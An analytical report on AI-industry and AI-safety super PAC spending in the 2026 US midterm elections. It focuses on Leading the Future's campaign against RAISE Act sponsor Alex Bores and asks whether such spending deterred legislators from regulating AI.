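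| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total announced | More than $140 million | $80 million |
| Received by its super PACs | $80.8 million | About $29 million |
| Spent for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15 million for |
| Backed candidates who won | At least 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures for Public First combine its two party arms. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) records $18.5 million in spending by the Democratic arm, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) records $7.9 million by the Republican arm. The two arms received about $23 million from Public First Action, so the public cannot trace most of their money to its original donors.

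NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher totals of more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These may include spending on state races, advertising by nonprofits and running costs. Public First spent more than Leading the Future according to these totals, but less according to the lower ones.

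Meta planned to spend $45 million on state elections through its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million through its California committee. Most of that money seems to have gone unspent for at least the first half of 2026. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, listed both committees as dormant in June and counted $1.9 million in spending by Meta through other committees in Texas and Illinois. State legislators have written the main American laws on frontier AI, so Meta's committees could threaten them more directly than a network that concentrates on Congress.

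### Why many advertisements left out AI

Leading the Future spent nearly $750,000 on early advertisements for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas. The advertisements called him a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Gold (2025) noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of them mentioned only "American technology investment" and the race with China. Public First did much the same. It supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, and ArcaMax quotes an advertisement for her that consisted of praise from President Trump.

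Advertisements like these are meant to win votes, and few voters in a Texas primary choose a candidate for his views on federal preemption. Talking about AI could also have hurt industry-backed candidates, because polls showed growing concern about the technology. A super PAC that leaves AI out of its advertisements can help a friendly candidate without making AI a more prominent issue, which by Culpepper's account should preserve business influence. Legislators still find out who paid, because super PACs file reports and announce their plans to journalists.

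Threats to legislators are harder to keep quiet than favours. If Leading the Future wanted other legislators to take an attack as a warning, it had to let them know that the attack was about AI regulation, and voters could then find out too.

### The RAISE Act and the attack on its sponsor

In November 2025, the network chose Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target. Bores was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan and had sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

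Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act were stricter. Its sponsors removed a requirement for annual outside audits before the legislature passed it in June 2025. The version that passed still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's SB 53. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

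Think Big's early advertisements against Bores were about immigration. They attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of that work. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, had co-founded Palantir.

Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts the final spending against Bores at $8.16 million, while Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million for him. At least two smaller committees also supported him, one with $1.9 million and the other with about $580,000. Fortune (2026) reported that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher. If all of Bloomberg's money went into the race, outside spending was roughly $18 million on each side.

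Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent and Bores 35 percent, according to HR NEWS (2026). It is hard to say how much the attack contributed to the four-point gap. Lasher had endorsements from Hochul, Bloomberg and the retiring congressman, and had been expected to win.

The attack may even have helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores was far from the frontrunner when the super PAC chose him, and that becoming its first target boosted his campaign. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said Bores had been polling in single digits before then (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Public First's $15 million could also explain much of his rise. In March the two networks gave journalists conflicting polls, and Transformer's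 *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* concluded that the effect of their advertisements was unclear.

The race left other legislators unsure how to avoid being targeted. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, so sponsoring an AI safety law had not been enough to attract an attack. Legislators could not easily tell whether to avoid such laws, avoid being their leading sponsor, or avoid running for Congress afterwards. OpenAI added to the confusion by supporting audits in Illinois while its president financed Leading the Future. The race therefore only partly met the first of Bachrach and Baratz's conditions, that the target knows what is expected.

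The second condition, that the target sees the penalty as a loss, was also in doubt. Bores said early in the race that the industry's openness about its motives had been "nothing but a benefit so far". He may have felt differently in June, but a legislator considering a bill would have seen that an attack could bring national attention and a wealthy ally.

### A quieter general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, and then cut back sharply. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and Public First $1.1 million, according to HR NEWS, which cites the same analysis. Only 31 percent of Leading the Future's general-election spending went to races that independent raters considered competitive. The network still had $34 million at that point.

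Sledge's sources attribute the retreat to public hostility towards AI and data centres. That is plausible, but Leading the Future may also have expected its money to have more effect in primaries, where few people vote, candidates are less well known, and voters cannot simply choose by party. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the network considered primaries more effective for building candidates' name recognition and influencing their approach to AI policy.

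Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, its largest bet in a competitive general election. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Democrats attacked Senator Jon Husted for voting for tax breaks for data centres, and he lost to Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped to defeat two years before.

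Most of Leading the Future's candidates won, but this is weak evidence of influence when a committee supports people who would have won anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows how large this effect was for Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such committees get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that these results have weakened that fear.

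Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A national swing this large would have defeated many Republicans whatever their views on AI, so their losses are not good evidence of a backlash against the industry.

The exit polls are better evidence, though they mostly concern data centres. In NBC's poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33 percent called them a major factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. According to other accounts of the poll, the question also covered AI. Two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But the economy and high prices mattered to more people than data centres did, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*.

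Opposing a data centre is also different from supporting audits or a right to sue. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed a data centre in their community. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, and only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. That is consistent with data centres having changed votes, but people who already disliked Republicans may also have turned against projects that Trump promoted.

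### Did anyone drop a bill?

There is little public evidence that any legislator dropped or softened a bill because they feared this spending. Several advocates say legislators were afraid, or that the donors wanted them to be. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. She was describing what the group intended rather than what it achieved, and did not name a bill that lawmakers had abandoned.

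We would expect a lack of examples whether the threat had failed or worked well. A legislator who drops a bill out of fear has good reason to call it premature instead. Journalists mostly covered races and donations, so they could easily have missed such a case. A better test would check whether members who faced difficult primaries introduced fewer AI bills after August 2025 than before, compared with members who were safe or retiring. Interviews with former staff might then show whether money was the reason.

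The RAISE Act is the most obvious candidate for a bill that the threat weakened. Hochul was up for election in 2026, and she agreed to sign the amended version only weeks after Leading the Future chose its first target. But she presented the law as setting a common standard with California, whose law Newsom had signed in September, and Trump had just issued his executive order against state AI laws. Either the aim of matching California or pressure from the order could have produced the same amendments, and nothing on the public record connects the amendments to the super PAC.

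Prominent sponsors of AI bills do not seem to have been deterred. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both ran for Congress and won with Public First's help. In Utah, Doug Fiefia made the industry's campaign money an issue in his own race for the state Senate and won. But all three had already made their names by regulating AI, so they had the least to gain from backing down. Legislators with only a mild interest in AI would be easier to deter, and researchers would have much more trouble identifying them.

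The threat was also narrow. According to Citation Needed's figures, all of Leading the Future's spending against candidates, about 22 percent of its total, targeted Bores. With hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures, a sponsor could reasonably have thought an attack unlikely. Carrying out the threat even once lost the network money and support. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it will spend in the 2028 elections, so the threat remains.

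Rewards were much more common than punishments, but they did not reliably change what politicians said. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later publicly supported state AI regulation. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California received nearly $600,000 in support and issued a statement close to the network's position. Panetta may have held that view already, which would have given the network a good reason to support him.

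Super PACs can also benefit from supporting legislators who already agree with them. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". If so, the industry can block a bill with only 41 senators who are unwilling to end debate, and helping allies keep their seats may be cheaper than frightening everyone else.

### Do rival committees cancel out?

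Public First's spending probably reduced the deterrent effect of Leading the Future's spending. A sponsor who expects $8 million against her and $15 million for her has less to fear than one who expects only the attack. But this protection is uncertain, because Public First supported just 17 candidates for Congress, and a legislator must decide on a bill long before she knows whether she will be one of them. Opponents can also use the support against her. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher suggested in a debate that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies supporting him.

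Both networks' spending drew public attention to AI by giving journalists a reason to cover the Bores race as a fight about AI, even when the advertisements were about something else. In Schattschneider's terms, this widened the conflict. Bores himself said that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The effect on voters is harder to establish. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune in June that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters. November's exit polls suggest that it mattered more than he thought, but local fights over data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks had also drawn attention to AI.

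Donors who favor AI regulation have begun to threaten legislators too. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the Guardrails Alliance, which employees of AI companies organized to support stronger regulation. The group spent more than $1 million on campaigns against two candidates, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint of Montana, both of whom lost, and says it will oppose industry-backed candidates. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects legislators to fear voters far more than the industry's money. If he is right, blocking an AI bill may now be riskier for a legislator than proposing one.

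This competition is likely to help safety rules more than liability rules. A legislator who proposes requiring safety plans can hope for Public First's support, but one who proposes a new right to sue AI companies has less reason to expect it. Leading the Future wants a federal framework that would override stronger state rules on liability too. Trial lawyers and parents' groups may support a legislator who takes up liability, but the AI industry's two largest campaign networks give her little reason to do so.
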